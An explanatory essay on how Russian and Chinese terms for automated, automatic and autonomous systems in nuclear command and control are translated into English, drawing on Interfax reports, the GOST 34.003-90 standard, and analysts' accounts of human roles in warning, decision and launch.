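# Automated or automatic: translating Russian and Chinese terms for machines in nuclear command

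## Nuclear command and the English words for machine control

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, equipment and procedures through which a state's leaders learn of an attack, choose a response and send orders to the weapons. English readers know the Russian and Chinese versions largely through translation, where one word can change the claim. *RVSN introduces fourth generation combat management system* (2015), an English-language report from the Russian news agency Interfax, described an "automatic" system for Russia's land-based missile force (RVSN is the force's Russian abbreviation). The system would send orders straight to the launchers, "bypassing the intermediate links". Readers could easily take this to mean a machine that fires missiles with nobody in between. Ten months later, Interfax's *RVSN to begin switching to automated combat control system in 2016* (2016) described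 the same system in nearly the same phrases but used the word "automated", which more naturally suggests a network that carries leaders' orders past the command posts along the way.

Nothing suggests that the equipment had changed. TASS, the state news agency, had already used "automated" for near-identical wording from the Defence Ministry in January 2014, so the 2015 "automatic" was probably a translator's choice. Russian standards distinguish *avtomatizirovannyi* (automated), for a system of people and the equipment that takes over part of their work, from *avtomaticheskii* (automatic), for a device that runs without human involvement. But using the right English word does little to prevent misreading. The trade website DefenseMirror reran the second Interfax item as *Russia Testing Fifth Generation Automated Combat Control System* (2016), under a picture of military robots, guns and drones.

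### The command chain

American texts call the whole system NC3, short for nuclear command, control and communications. The Pentagon assigns it five functions, which Cortino and Murphy (2026) list in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. The functions are monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, directing forces and managing them. Some of that is peacetime work, such as training crews. A different division is more useful for following a single launch order: detecting an attack, assessing it, deciding, transmitting the order and launching. In a real crisis these steps would overlap, as Cortino and Murphy warn the Pentagon's functions would.

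Machines already detect missile launches. Satellites pick up the heat of a rocket within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars track the missile further along its path. According to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, an earlier primer from the same institute, American software automatically generates an alert once incoming data cross preset thresholds. Two independent kinds of sensor have to register the threat before it does so.

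Assessment means working out whether the attack is real, how large it is and where it is heading. American software calculates each missile's trajectory, point of impact and time to target, and compares the tracks with intelligence databases, while analysts check the results. Russian designers appear to have automated more of the assessment. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, reports that the Russian early-warning system moves from one threat level to the next automatically. The operator reports the warning over a separate channel and can argue that it is an error. The designers originally planned a visual channel for the satellite part of the system, so that an operator could judge the picture, but later dropped it. They argued that highly qualified specialists write the algorithm and keep testing it, whereas an operator has less training and is subject to emotion.

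In every official account, people make the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the United States, the President alone decides, and the US Department of Defense describes a briefing on the likely results and legal implications, with advice from the Defense Secretary and senior commanders. Software can lay out the options and their consequences, but Saltini and colleagues state that such systems do not make autonomous launch decisions. They also quote General Anthony Cotton, who led US Strategic Command in 2025, calling artificial intelligence "central" to modernising NC3, though with human judgement as the final authority on nuclear use. In Russia, the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff have portable terminals, and Ryabikhin writes that permission to use nuclear weapons requires a code from at least two of them. In China, only the top civilian and military leaders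 may authorise use, according to Cunningham's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China* (2019).

Most of the Russian and Chinese "automated" systems belong under transmission. An earlier generation of the Russian network sends launch orders, collects reports, monitors individual missiles and can retarget them, according to a summary of the missile force commander's remarks on analyst Pavel Podvig's website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2008). The Chinese missile force's automated command system, in Cunningham's account, transmits commands, combines intelligence and lets commanders watch a launch in real time. It also allows top leaders to skip levels in the chain of command, which is much the same feature as Interfax's "bypassing the intermediate links". This feature does not remove the leaders from the chain of command in either country.

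Launching is the shortest step. Lewis, an American specialist on nuclear weapons, puts the US launch process at two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for those on submarines. The 2015 Interfax item does contain news about the human role in this step. If an order can go directly to a launcher, officers at intermediate posts lose the chance to delay it or to notice that something is wrong. So the human role in carrying out an order may well have shrunk, but not the role in giving one.

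The sentence "a machine decides" therefore makes five different claims:

| Step | What "a machine decides" would mean | What it would leave to people |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Software classifies a sensor reading as a missile and raises an alert | Checking the alert, and every later step |
| Assessing | Software rates the attack as real and estimates its size | Accepting or rejecting that rating, then choosing a response |
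| Deciding | Software chooses to use nuclear weapons | Only the conditions they set beforehand |
| Transmitting | Software picks the route for the order and the posts to skip | Giving the order |
| Launching | Equipment at the launcher fires on a valid code | Giving the order |

Something close to the top row happens routinely. The middle row describes the case that alarms people, and evidence for any other row does not prove that it exists. The rows are still connected, because a president with only a few minutes to decide depends heavily on the software's earlier output.

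### Three launch timings

How heavily nuclear command relies on machines depends on when the order goes out. An attacker's intercontinental missile takes about thirty minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. Satellites report it in the first few minutes, and radars some time after that. American warning radars of the 1960s gave about fifteen minutes' notice, according to the National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified US documents.

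*Launch on warning* means launching after sensors have detected incoming missiles but before any warhead has exploded, between the first minutes of the attack and minute thirty. *Launch under attack* means launching after the first warheads have exploded, from about minute thirty, while others are still arriving. *Retaliation after absorbing an attack* ("retaliation after ride-out" in American documents) means launching later still, with whatever weapons have survived.

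Under launch on warning, leaders have only sensor data and a person's or program's interpretation of it. American officials saw the appeal of the approach early on. In 1959 the scientist Jerome Wiesner, quoted by the National Security Archive, noted that electronic warning could give the United States time to fire its missiles before Soviet ones destroyed them. A 1975 Project RAND report, also in the Archive's collection, estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the President's decision. On the rounded thirty-minute timeline used here, the last useful moment for a decision is therefore near minute twenty-three, and detection and assessment take up most of the time before that. Lewis estimates in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* that the President would have two or three minutes at best to weigh the options.

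Explosions on a country's own soil provide evidence of an attack that does not depend on satellites or warning radars, so a leader who waits for them runs much less risk of answering a false alarm. The Soviet command system seems to have used such evidence. According to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019), Soviet leaders who received a warning could issue a "preliminary command", which made a launch physically possible and authorised the military to fire later if certain conditions were met, including confirmed nuclear detonations. This arrangement fits awkwardly into any five-step chain, because people make a conditional decision early and someone or something else later checks whether the conditions are met. Much of the argument over Perimeter, the Soviet backup system that English writers often call Dead Hand, is about who or what makes that check.

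A state that rides out the whole attack before responding has more time to decide, but it may lose the means to carry out its decision. Retaliation then depends on whether the order can reach the surviving launchers.

"Launch under attack" can be ambiguous even in English. Lewis describes the American policy of that name as the option to fire after Russian missiles have taken off but before they destroy their targets. By the definitions above, that is launch on warning. A translator who uses "launch under attack" for a Russian phrase may mean that warheads have already exploded, but an American reader may not understand it that way.

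### "Automated", "automatic", "autonomous" and the human in the loop

In ordinary English, something is automatic if it works by itself, like a door that opens when a person walks up to it. Something is automated if machines have taken over some or all of the work that people used to do, so an automated warehouse may still employ hundreds of people. "Autonomous" suggests more than either word, namely a machine that decides what to do in circumstances nobody specified in advance. These are tendencies of usage, and most speakers would not notice anything odd about "automated door."

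Military English is not much stricter. POST's *Automation in Military Operations* (2022), a briefing for the UK Parliament, says that people sometimes use the key terms interchangeably. It then uses one of the two words to define the other, describing an automated system as one that has instructions to perform tasks "automatically" within limits that humans set. The UK Ministry of Defence (2015), in an archived doctrine note on unmanned aircraft, complained that "autonomous" and "automated" had widely differing definitions even within the UK. Both words also appear in descriptions of the Phalanx, a ship's gun for shooting down incoming missiles. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to a parliamentary committee, notes that British doctrine called it an "automated" weapon, yet it detects and tracks targets by itself once the crew has switched it to "automatic mode".

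In some texts, "autonomous" has a technical meaning distinct from "automatic". MCDC, a multinational military research programme, reserves "automatic" for functions with fixed inputs, rules and outputs, and associates autonomy with learning, problem solving and unpredictable surroundings. But Cortino and Murphy define autonomous command and control as a system that executes operations without human input. That definition could include a very old and simple mechanism, or anything a Russian engineer would call *avtomaticheskii*. An English reader who sees "autonomous" in a translated text therefore cannot tell from the word alone whether artificial intelligence is involved.

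The usual reassurance that there is a "human in the loop" has a different weakness, which is that it does not specify where in the process the human is. Two primers from the Institute for Security and Technology, published ten months apart, use the phrase differently. For Cortino and Murphy, the human in the loop is the responsible decision-maker on the use of lethal force. For Saltini and colleagues, the phrase refers to the analysts and commanders who verify the software's output at the assessment stage. If a president personally ordered a launch based on a computer assessment that nobody had checked, there would be a human in the loop in Cortino and Murphy's sense but not in Saltini and colleagues'. The US government objects to the phrase for another reason, which Cortino and Murphy report from a 2024 United Nations document. It argues that the phrase obscures how many platforms already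 in common use involve minimal human interaction.

It is better to name the step being controlled. Cortino and Murphy record that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at their November 2024 meeting that people should keep control of "the decision to use nuclear weapons". That wording does not cover detection or assessment, so it would allow a fully automatic warning system.

### How foreign wording reaches English readers

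English readers seldom see the original Russian or Chinese. Sometimes they read a government translation, such as the CIA's *The Preparation for Combat Operations of a Regiment Armed with R-12 Missiles* (1962), a "verbatim translation" of an article from a secret Soviet bulletin for missile officers. The agency restricted its circulation to protect the source, so few outsiders could question a word. News agencies work faster and condense official statements, usually without naming a translator. Machine translation, which has its own patterns in choosing between near-synonyms, was already in use in this field by 1991. Voronin and Stolyarov's *Launch Preparation and Rocket Launching* (1991) is a "partially edited machine translation" that a US government office made of a Soviet book from 1972.

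The remaining route is analysts' paraphrase, which is probably the most influential in policy debates. Cunningham worked from Chinese officers' textbooks and military newspapers, and when she writes "automated command system" the reader relies on her choice of word. She gives the Chinese for some terms, such as *zhihui zhuanwang* for a dedicated command network, so readers can check those. Ryabikhin writes "Automated (computer aided)" in the name of the Russian system, a clumsy gloss that would have prevented the misreading of Interfax. Routes can also combine. The 2016 wording went from the ministry to Interfax and then to DefenseMirror, which added the reference to robots.

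A translator may render two or more distinct source-language words with one English word and lose the distinction, which can be called *flattening*. If a translator uses "automatic" for both the Russian adjective meaning "automatic" and the one meaning "automated", staffed networks look like machines that launch on their own, which overstates the machine's role. This error gets most of the attention because it makes headlines.

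A careful translator can make the opposite, less noticeable error of writing "automated" everywhere, which hides the functions that do run without a person. The Russian warning system that Ryabikhin describes has operators, so "automated" is a fair word for the whole system. But a reader who knew only that word would probably picture an officer approving each rise in the threat level. On Ryabikhin's account, the level rises by itself and the officer may object afterwards.

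## "Automated" and "automatic" in Russian standards and missile-force usage

Russian and English build this pair of words in much the same way. *Avtomatizirovannyi* is the past participle of *avtomatizirovat'*, "to automate", and describes something that people have equipped with automation. *Avtomaticheskii* is an adjective from *avtomat*, a self-acting device, and means "self-acting". "Automated" and "automatic" are therefore the right translations. However, English speakers often use the two interchangeably, while Russian engineers work with official definitions.

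The two Russian terms also differ in what the modifier describes. The participle in *avtomatizirovannaya sistema upravleniya*, "automated control system", describes the system, while the adjective in *sistema avtomaticheskogo upravleniya*, "system of automatic control", describes the control, which a device such as an autopilot performs alone. In English, engineers call the second kind an "automatic control system", and a translator used to that phrase can easily write it for the first kind as well.

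### Definitions in the 1990 standard

The definitions are in GOST 34.003-90, *Автоматизированные системы. Термины и определения* ("Automated Systems: Terms and Definitions", 1990), which took effect on 1 January 1992. GOST is the name for Soviet and later Russian state standards. Russia has since adopted a successor, GOST R 59853-2021, but the 1990 text was current when the missile force announced its new command systems in the 2010s.

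Entry 1.1 of the standard defines an *avtomatizirovannaya sistema* as a system made up of personnel and the equipment that automates their work, which uses information technology to perform set functions. Entry 2.12 defines the equipment as every component of the system except the people. An automated system therefore includes people by definition, and without them it is only equipment. The standard's examples of an "automated workplace" include those of an engineer and an accountant, who work with computers rather than being replaced by them.

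Much of the work inside an automated system is automatic. Entry 1.4 defines a task of an automated system as a formalised set of automatic actions that leads to a result of a given kind. An annex distinguishes an automated process, which people and automation equipment carry out together, from an automatic process, which runs without a person taking part. The standard has no general entry for an "automatic system", but entry 7.2 covers one kind, found in industrial plants. Its English column calls this a "local automatic system", and the entry defines it as a system of automation devices that autonomously controls or monitors the plant or part of it, with no mention of staff. A Russian author can thus call a system automated and one of its functions automatic without contradiction, but translating both words the same way hides the distinction.

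The standard has only one military entry, which defines the "stability" of a military automated control system as a combination of survivability, resistance to jamming and reliability. The standard's terms are compulsory in technical documentation on automated systems but only recommended for scientific and teaching literature, and press officers and newspapers do not have to follow them. A system's official name is therefore better evidence than an adjective used in an interview.

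### How the missile force uses the words

According to *False alarms and incidents* (Podvig 2025), a missile launch in the early 1960s would have begun with the unit responsible for nuclear weapons fitting the warhead and handing the armed missile over to its crew. The General Staff would have sent the launch order over the general-purpose military communication system, since the crews did not yet have a dedicated network. Soviet planners assumed that a crisis would give them enough time for these steps.

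The force later built dedicated systems to carry the orders, each called an *avtomatizirovannaya sistema boevogo upravleniya* (ASBU), or "automated system for combat command and control". The last word, *upravlenie*, is also hard to translate. The force reported a third generation in 2008, began work on a fourth in about 2011 and planned to introduce parts of a fifth from 2016. At that pace, each generation is probably a moderate upgrade, so the term "fifth-generation" is no reason to expect a new kind of machine.

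Translators were already choosing different words for the fourth-generation system. DefenceTalk's *Strategic Missile Forces upgrade command and control systems* reports that the force's commander, Sergei Karakayev, described "automated control systems" with triple-redundant communications in an interview with the newspaper *Izvestia*. In Poland, Altair's *Nowy system dowodzenia RWSN* (2011) called the fourth-generation system *automatyczny*, "automatic", though it could have used *zautomatyzowany*, the Polish participle that matches the Russian one.

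Karakayev has apparently drawn the distinction himself. According to English summaries of a survey by Shakirov, *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), he said that the system for delivering combat orders is automated but not automatic. His exact words would be valuable because they would show the officer in charge using both terms side by side, but a summary of a translation is weak evidence for which of two similar adjectives he chose. Firmer evidence comes from Russian military authors quoted by Shakirov, who write of command authorities making decisions "using the available automated systems", which describes the system as a tool for the people who decide.

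Ryabikhin, who served in the Soviet air force, follows the same usage in English. He keeps "automatic" for narrower things, such as a subsystem that monitors the readiness of the early-warning network. His "computer aided" gloss on "automated" has a precedent in GOST, which gives English equivalents for many of its terms. The Russian for computer-aided design is literally "system of automated design", and the drafters translated it as CAD. An engineer who uses CAD still does the designing. The gloss can mislead, though, because "aided" suggests that a person does most of the work, which the Russian word does not imply.

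Russian writers are not always careful either. Vasily Burenok, president of the Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences, complains of a "fashionable tendency" in the Russian media and military literature to confuse automated command systems with artificial intelligence, according to a NATO Defense College review of his article. The European Leadership Network, the think tank that commissioned Shakirov's survey, says the lack of a common language complicates discussion within and between countries, and suggests a shared glossary. A wrong term in a translation may therefore be a faithful rendering of a mistake in the Russian source.

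### One system in two Interfax reports

The Interfax reports of May 2015 and March 2016 are a good test case because they describe the same fifth-generation system and share much of their content.

| Subject | Interfax, May 2015 | Interfax, March 2016 | Step in the command chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the system | "integrated automatic combat management system" | "integrated automated combat control system" | None |
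| Route of the order | "directly to launch systems, bypassing the intermediate links" | "reach directly launch systems, bypassing any in-between elements" | Transmitting |
| Targeting | "promptly re-direct missiles" | "promptly direct missiles" | Transmitting, if the new targets travel with the orders |
| Routine work | "management of daily command activities" | "day-to-day activity of the RVSN command" | None |

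The Russian text of the 2015 statement would settle which adjective the Defence Ministry used. Without it, the strongest evidence is the system's name. The A in ASBU stands for *avtomatizirovannaya* ("automated"), and GOST defines an "integrated automated system" as two or more automated systems so closely linked that they can be treated as one, but does not define "integrated automatic system". The 2015 translator was probably working from the standard phrase and changed "automated" to "automatic".

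Colonel Igor Yegorov, the press officer whom Interfax quoted in 2015, may have said "automatic", but that would not change much, because everything else he described concerns communications: better channels, longer range, more freedom for mobile launchers to choose their patrol routes, and reports sent back by wire, radio and satellite. The 2016 report adds that the system is ergonomic and has "a more convenient user interface", which suggests that it is built for human operators rather than to launch missiles on its own.

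"Bypassing" is the word most likely to alarm an English reader. Interfax later reported, in 2016, that commands from the combat control centres would reach "both control points of various ranks and immediately launch systems". A control centre still sends the order and the intermediate posts still receive it, so a better description may be that the order goes to everybody at once instead of being passed down from one headquarters to the next. An army would get the same effect if a gun crew could hear the top commander's radio orders at the same time as the corps, division and regiment above it.

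A hurried reader could also take "immediately launch systems" in the same sentence as a verb and its object, as though the commands launched something at once. The Russian was probably *neposredstvenno*, which can mean "immediately" in the sense of "with nothing in between". The report's last sentence makes the same point with the word "directly". The translator chose the right adjective for the system, but this phrase can still be read as describing automatic launch.

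Direct delivery was not new either. Signal-A, a Soviet command system of the 1980s, seems to have been able to send launch orders to individual silos. If so, officers at intermediate posts lost much of their chance to hold up an order to a silo decades before either report. The newer generations may have mostly improved the command of mobile missiles, since both reports connect the improvements with the Yars launchers and their patrols, but neither gives enough detail to be sure.

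Ryabikhin writes that the fifth-generation system can provide "inflight targeting" for modern missiles, which would mean changing a missile's target after launch, but neither Interfax version mentions flight. A more modest reading is that crews can quickly give a missile on the ground a new target, an ability the force had already claimed for the third generation in 2008. Before citing inflight targeting, it would be worth finding a Russian source that states when the target changes.

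This terminology does not establish who decides on nuclear use, and sources on launch authority differ over which people hold it. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the supreme commander uses the command system to order a strike after the forces have gone on high alert and the system has switched from regular duty to combat mode. Under Ryabikhin's two-code rule, no single leader could authorise a strike alone. *Strategic Command and Control*, an undated overview from the Federation of American Scientists, states that the General Staff holds the unlock and launch codes and can start a missile attack with or without permission from the political leadership. If that is right, the generals could act without the president, regardless of whether the network is automated or automatic.

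A safer English version of the 2015 sentence would be "The new automated command system can send a launch order straight to the launchers as well as to the command posts in between."

### What "automated" leaves open

The Russian term "automated" does not establish that a person controls the launch. The standard includes people in an automated system but does not specify at which step they act or whether they can stop anything.

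GOST requires little human involvement in an automated system. It defines a user as anyone who takes part in the system's operation or uses its results, so an officer who only reads a message on a screen would qualify. For industrial plants, the standard describes a control function as collecting information, assessing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and it reserves none of these stages for the staff. It also defines a mode in which a person guides the solution of a task by changing its conditions, and another in which a person performs the function alone, but an automated system need not use either for any particular function.

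An automated system, as the standard defines it, could handle a launch order in at least three ways. The equipment could hold the order until a duty officer confirms it, send it unless the officer stops it within ten seconds, or send it and leave the officer only to log it. A spokesman could truthfully describe all three as "automated, not automatic". Yet the first gives the officer a real veto, the second gives him one only if he acts in time, and the third gives him none. Knowing what happens when the officer does nothing would be more useful than the label.

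The standard does indicate where such details belong. It has one entry for the documents that set out the rights and duties of a system's users and staff, and another for the algorithm that sets the order in which the system's components act. Those documents are secret for a nuclear command system, so outsiders have to rely on occasional statements about particular cases.

Some of those statements describe people making the judgement. *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* includes a Russian account of one missile launch, apparently in March 2022. Radars and command posts detected the launch, but personnel made the final decision on whether it was valid after analysing the missile's parameters. The work appears to be divided similarly at the Don-2N missile-defence radar near Moscow. It was designed to detect targets automatically, but according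 to secondhand accounts an operator still has to press a button before interceptors are fired.

In the launch example, staff examining a single missile have more time than they would in a mass attack, and validating a detection is part of assessment, which comes before any decision to retaliate. Firing an interceptor is a defensive act, so a button for that is not evidence of a button for nuclear missiles. The launch example also seems to conflict with Ryabikhin's account of early warning, in which the threat level rises without waiting for the operator. The two accounts may describe different stages, with the program raising the level and people later deciding whether to believe it. In that case, the warning may reach the leadership before those people have decided.

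*C3I False Alarms* describes a similar case from 30 July 1978, when a warning unit at Irkutsk, in Siberia, detected a Chinese test missile heading for the Taklamakan Desert, inside China. The program should have ignored the missile, but it sent a missile-attack signal to the command posts. It corrected the error 25 seconds later by showing the point of impact on Chinese territory. To save computer memory, the programmers had stored a simplified outline of the area the system protected, which did not match the real border. The account mentions no operator approving the alarm or the correction. "Automated" would be an accurate word for a warning system with a staffed unit, but readers could not tell from it that the system might send an attack signal without an operator's approval.

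The English text of that account also obscures human involvement in a phrase that contains neither "automated" nor "automatic". In its next entry, for March 1979, "the calculation of the CP" (command post) carries out a check on the program of a reserve computer. The Russian word was almost certainly *raschyot*, which can mean either a calculation or a crew. Soldiers were testing the computer, but a reader of the English phrase would find no evidence of them.

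"Automated" also doesn't indicate how much of the work machines do. Riddle's *Artificial intelligence in the Russian army* describes the automation of entire military command-and-control processes as still purely theoretical, even though Russian developers are working on target recognition with an option for automatic shootdown. A force can therefore have automated command systems for decades and still be a long way from automating command as a whole. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* keeps the participle in "automated C2 system". This is a correct translation, but writers who use it still need to say which functions they mean.

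Even a clear human veto may be a weaker safeguard than it seems. Stefanovich, a researcher at the Russian Academy of Sciences, expects people to remain in the cycle of assessing a situation, deciding and using weapons. He sees a much greater threat in the possibility that officers will come to form their views solely from a machine's conclusions. An officer would still press the button, and every official description of the system as automated would still be true. A contribution to Russia Matters' *AI and Nuclear Command, Control and Communications* argues that computers already process the information on which people base nuclear decisions, and that the design of the command network and the assumptions behind it matter more than the AI's sophistication. The border outline at Irkutsk was one such assumption, and no AI was involved.

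Like the standard, official assurances leave the human role unclear. Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, found that all five recognised nuclear-weapon states, including Russia and China, stress human oversight of nuclear decisions and accept the idea of keeping humans in the loop, but she could not tell how far they mean the same thing by it. A Russian official who calls the command system "automated" is saying that people are part of it, but not what those people can refuse to do.

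## Russian words for control, monitoring and machine intelligence

English translators often use "control" for two Russian words with different meanings. *Upravlenie* means steering, managing or commanding something, while *kontrol'* usually means checking it, or watching it in order to check. On a Russian bus, the driver's job is *upravlenie*, and the *kontrolyor* inspects the tickets.

A usage note for learners, learnercraft's *control*, describes the English word as a false friend for speakers of some languages, because it generally means managing or directing, not checking or inspecting. In its examples, police control a crowd but check people's papers. The inspecting sense remains in a few set phrases, such as "passport control".

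The Russian words overlap a little too. The Russian term for "arms control" uses *kontrol'*, although arms control involves limiting weapons as well as inspecting them. *Upravlenie* is so broad that UN translators have used it for "administration". The dictionary meanings are therefore a starting point, and translators also need the context to determine what each word means.

### "Human control" at the United Nations

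In 2025 Russia sent the UN a paper on military uses of artificial intelligence, *Документ Российской Федерации во исполнение резолюции ГА ООН 79/239* ("Document of the Russian Federation pursuant to General Assembly resolution 79/239"). Russia supplied an unofficial English version, and UN translators made another for the UN's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025). The paper covers AI-enabled weapons in general and does not mention nuclear forces, but its English versions show how official translators render the two words.

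| Russian phrase, translated literally | Russian Federation's English | United Nations' English |
|---|---|---|
| human *kontrol'* over the functioning of the systems | "human control over the operation" | "humans should have control over the operation" |
| the operator's continuous *kontrol'* over the actions of the systems | "continuous operator monitoring of the actions" | "continuous monitoring of the operations" |
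| *kontrol'* of the production process | "control over the production process" | "Monitoring the manufacture" |
| direct *upravlenie* | "direct control" | "direct control" |
| admitting trained people to *upravlenie* (*kontrol'*) | "management (control)" | "operate (control) them" |

The top two rows have the same Russian noun, followed by the same preposition. Both sets of translators wrote "control" where the paper states a principle and "monitoring" where it lists precautions. Each choice is sensible on its own, but an English reader cannot tell that the principle and the precaution share a word. A commentator might have reported that Russia no longer promises human control if the translators had written "monitoring" throughout, while using "control" throughout would have made the operator seem to steer the weapon at every moment.

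The paper's most awkward English sentence translates both *kontrol'* and *upravlenie* as "control". In the Russian, states may choose their own forms of human *kontrol'*, which need not rest solely on direct *upravlenie*. This is a fairly ordinary remark that somebody can oversee a machine without operating it. In Russia's English version, human control "can be ensured by means other than direct control", which seems to partly withdraw the commitment to human control. The English is closer to the 2025 Russian in a follow-up paper, Russian Federation (2026), where the forms of human control "are not necessarily ensured exclusively through direct control".

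The Russian text supports a meaning of *kontrol'* somewhere between steering and watching. The listed methods of *kontrol'* include making the weapon more reliable, testing it in realistic conditions, restricting its targets, area and running time, and inspecting the production line. People can do much of this before the weapon leaves the depot. However, the paper also calls for a way to intervene and switch the weapon off, which is more than monitoring. "Oversight" is probably the best single English word, and a commentary from West Point's Lieber Institute, *No New Rules Needed* (2026), uses it in its subtitle.

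Even the power to intervene may not belong to a person, because the paper gives it to a human operator "or" to what both English versions call an "upper-level control system". In military usage the Russian term, *sistema upravleniya*, could also mean a higher headquarters with its staff and equipment, though an English reader will picture a second computer. The paper does not specify which is meant, and the difference matters a good deal for a promise of human control.

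Russia has little reason to use more exact terms. It rejects the phrase "meaningful human control", which other states favour, and argues in its 2026 paper that talks on restrictions would be premature until governments agree on a "basic language", including a definition of AI. Better translation would remove accidental confusion, but the disagreement would remain.

Translation from English into Russian can weaken the phrase "human control". The UN report records that several states want to keep human control over nuclear weapons, and that they worry about AI entering nuclear command, control and communication systems. The UN's Russian version translates the first "control" as *kontrol'* and the second as *upravlenie*. Both are correct, but a Russian reader could take *kontrol'* to mean supervision, while an English reader would probably take "control" to mean that a person is in charge.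 The loss is likely small, since the phrase is well established in Russian diplomacy. The larger risk is that an analyst translates the Russian back into English as "human monitoring of nuclear weapons" and wrongly reports a retreat from human control.

In nuclear command, translating *kontrol'* as "control" can mislead readers mainly about who decides to use the weapons. "Human control" suggests that a person makes that decision, but the Russian word could equally describe an officer who checks a computer's assessment or confirms that an order has reached the launchers. A claim that a person decides needs support from another word in the text, such as *reshenie* ("decision").

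The 2025 paper does use *reshenie* (decision), but its two English versions translate the passage differently. In the Russian, people always remain responsible for decisions to use force, and the UN translation keeps that meaning. Russia's own translation makes a person responsible for "his decisions to use force". The word "his" is not in the Russian, and it seems to exclude decisions made by a machine. Even the Russian wording is a weaker guarantee than requiring a person to make the decision, because a commander can be responsible for a decision that software has in effect made for him.

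### What an "automated control system" controls

*Upravlenie* is also the last word in *avtomatizirovannaya sistema upravleniya*, usually translated as "automated control system". In Russian military writing, the term may refer to software for headquarters staff, a network that carries orders (such as the nuclear system ASBU), or equipment that aims a gun. The English phrase brings to mind a thermostat or an autopilot.

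The best guide in English to the staff software is McDermott and Bartles (2020), *The Russian Military Decision-Making Process & Automated Command and Control*. The phrase "command and control" in the title makes clear that commanders are involved. McDermott and Bartles write that in the early 2000s the Russian forces could not pass digital communications through their command structures and relied on paper. The reforms that began in 2008 aimed to speed up headquarters so that Russian commanders could act faster than an opponent, and the machines were meant to help officers produce and deliver orders sooner.

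McDermott and Bartles also warn that Western terms do not quite fit Russian practice. Russian military publications use the standard American phrase "military decision-making process" only for foreign armies. The nearest Russian procedure centres on the *boevoi prikaz*, or battle order, which a Russian military dictionary says should exclude "the possibility of different interpretations". A commander may issue it in writing or aloud. The current regulations are secret, so they reconstructed the process from journals, training materials and conversations with officers. Their account is good evidence of what automation is for, but weaker on exactly who approves what.

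CSIS describes a much more ambitious system under nearly the same name, a single "automated command and control system for forces and weapons" linking sensors, commanders and weapons. Its components include information systems and workstations spread across the command hierarchy. The system would show the situation on operators' screens, pass on orders, alerts and targeting instructions, and file documents. The filing matters because drafting, presenting and approving documents takes up over 55 percent of commanders' time when they plan and run a mission.

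Russia has not joined its sensors to its weapons in one automatic loop, though the description alone could suggest that it has. An earlier tactical version appeared in exercises in 2016 and went into production by 2018, but reports from the field described unreliable data links and poor resistance to jamming. Designers still use paper questionnaires to collect much of the information about what users need. Since the full-scale war in Ukraine exposed these problems, the military has put more effort into smaller programs for particular battlefield jobs.

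One of those programs, Glaz/Groza, is a fire-control system in the narrow sense. A drone operator puts the crosshair on a target and marks it with one click. The Glaz software extracts the coordinates and sends them to a tablet running Groza, which calculates the range, direction and elevation for the gun from firing tables. An officer then sends the result to the gun crew. After the first shell lands, the operator marks the point of impact and Groza corrects the aim. According to CSIS, the system has cut the time from detection to impact from hours to a few minutes.

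The term "automated control system" can mislead because it covers systems used at three steps of the command chain. Staff software mostly helps with assessing the situation, order networks with transmitting orders, and fire-control systems with launching weapons. Progress in one is weak evidence of progress in the others, so a faster way to aim mortars does not show that Russia has changed how it launches nuclear missiles.

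Russian authors often add a noun that shows which sense of *upravlenie* they mean. *Upravlenie voiskami* is the command of troops, and *upravlenie ognyom* is fire control. A translator who drops the noun, or a journalist who shortens the phrase to "control system", loses the most useful part.

### Automation and "intellectualization"

Russian military writers distinguish *avtomatizatsiya* (automation) from *intellektualizatsiya* (adding artificial intelligence to a system). The Chinese term *zhinenghua* is roughly comparable to *intellektualizatsiya*. The literal English "intellectualization" is a poor translation because it sounds like a term from psychoanalysis. "Adding AI" is clearer, if the author means AI.

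Vasily Burenok, the weapons scientist who complained of a "fashionable tendency" to confuse the two, explained the difference in the April 2021 issue of *Military Thought*, the journal of the Russian General Staff. *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare* (Fink, 2021) summarises his argument. Burenok uses "intellectualization" to mean a computer's ability to make decisions under serious uncertainty, from mixed and incomplete information, while the situation keeps changing. He says the system should also learn, and improve its own software when it encounters a situation its algorithms did not cover.

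By Burenok's definition, the program behind Groza's firing tables is automation rather than AI. It works quickly and saves the crew a lot of arithmetic, but it applies rules that somebody loaded beforehand. To count as AI, it would have to work out a new method when the old one failed.

He expects military AI to do a narrow range of jobs, as automated systems do, rather than be a general-purpose mind, because building a system to do everything a person can would waste effort. He also considers weapons easier to automate than the command of troops, because similar situations do not recur in battle and nobody can write an algorithm for all of them. In 2021, therefore, the automation of command was "only a tool for preparing the initial information" on which the commander decided. For understanding the deciding step, this description is more useful than official statements that a system is "automated",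 because it shows what the machine hands over and to whom.

Burenok's definition is stricter than most. Most Western analysts would call a program AI if engineers trained it to recognise tanks in drone footage and then left it unchanged in the field, but it might not meet his definition. It is therefore risky to compare his remarks with those of CSIS, which reports that Russian specialists rate their image and signal recognition as fairly mature. The two could disagree about how much AI Russia has even if they agreed on what each Russian system can do.

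Burenok complained that Russian authors apply *iskusstvennyi intellekt* ("artificial intelligence") even to objects with little programming and simple algorithms. He worried that this would draw effort away from "true AI", so he was defending a research programme as well as a definition. If a Russian journalist uses the term for an ordinary programmed system, "artificial intelligence" is the correct translation, but it preserves the exaggeration.

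Chatham House, a London think tank, cites Bylina, a Russian electronic-warfare system, as one publicly discussed as having AI capabilities. News reports describe automated "decision support" that can independently pick out radios, radars and satellites, decide how to jam them and send orders to the jamming stations. The term "decision support" suggests that a person makes the decisions, but the reports say the system decides how to jam. Nothing in the description requires learning, since a program could match each type of signal to a suitable jammer from a fixed list. Bylina may contain AI, but the word "independently" does not establish that it does.

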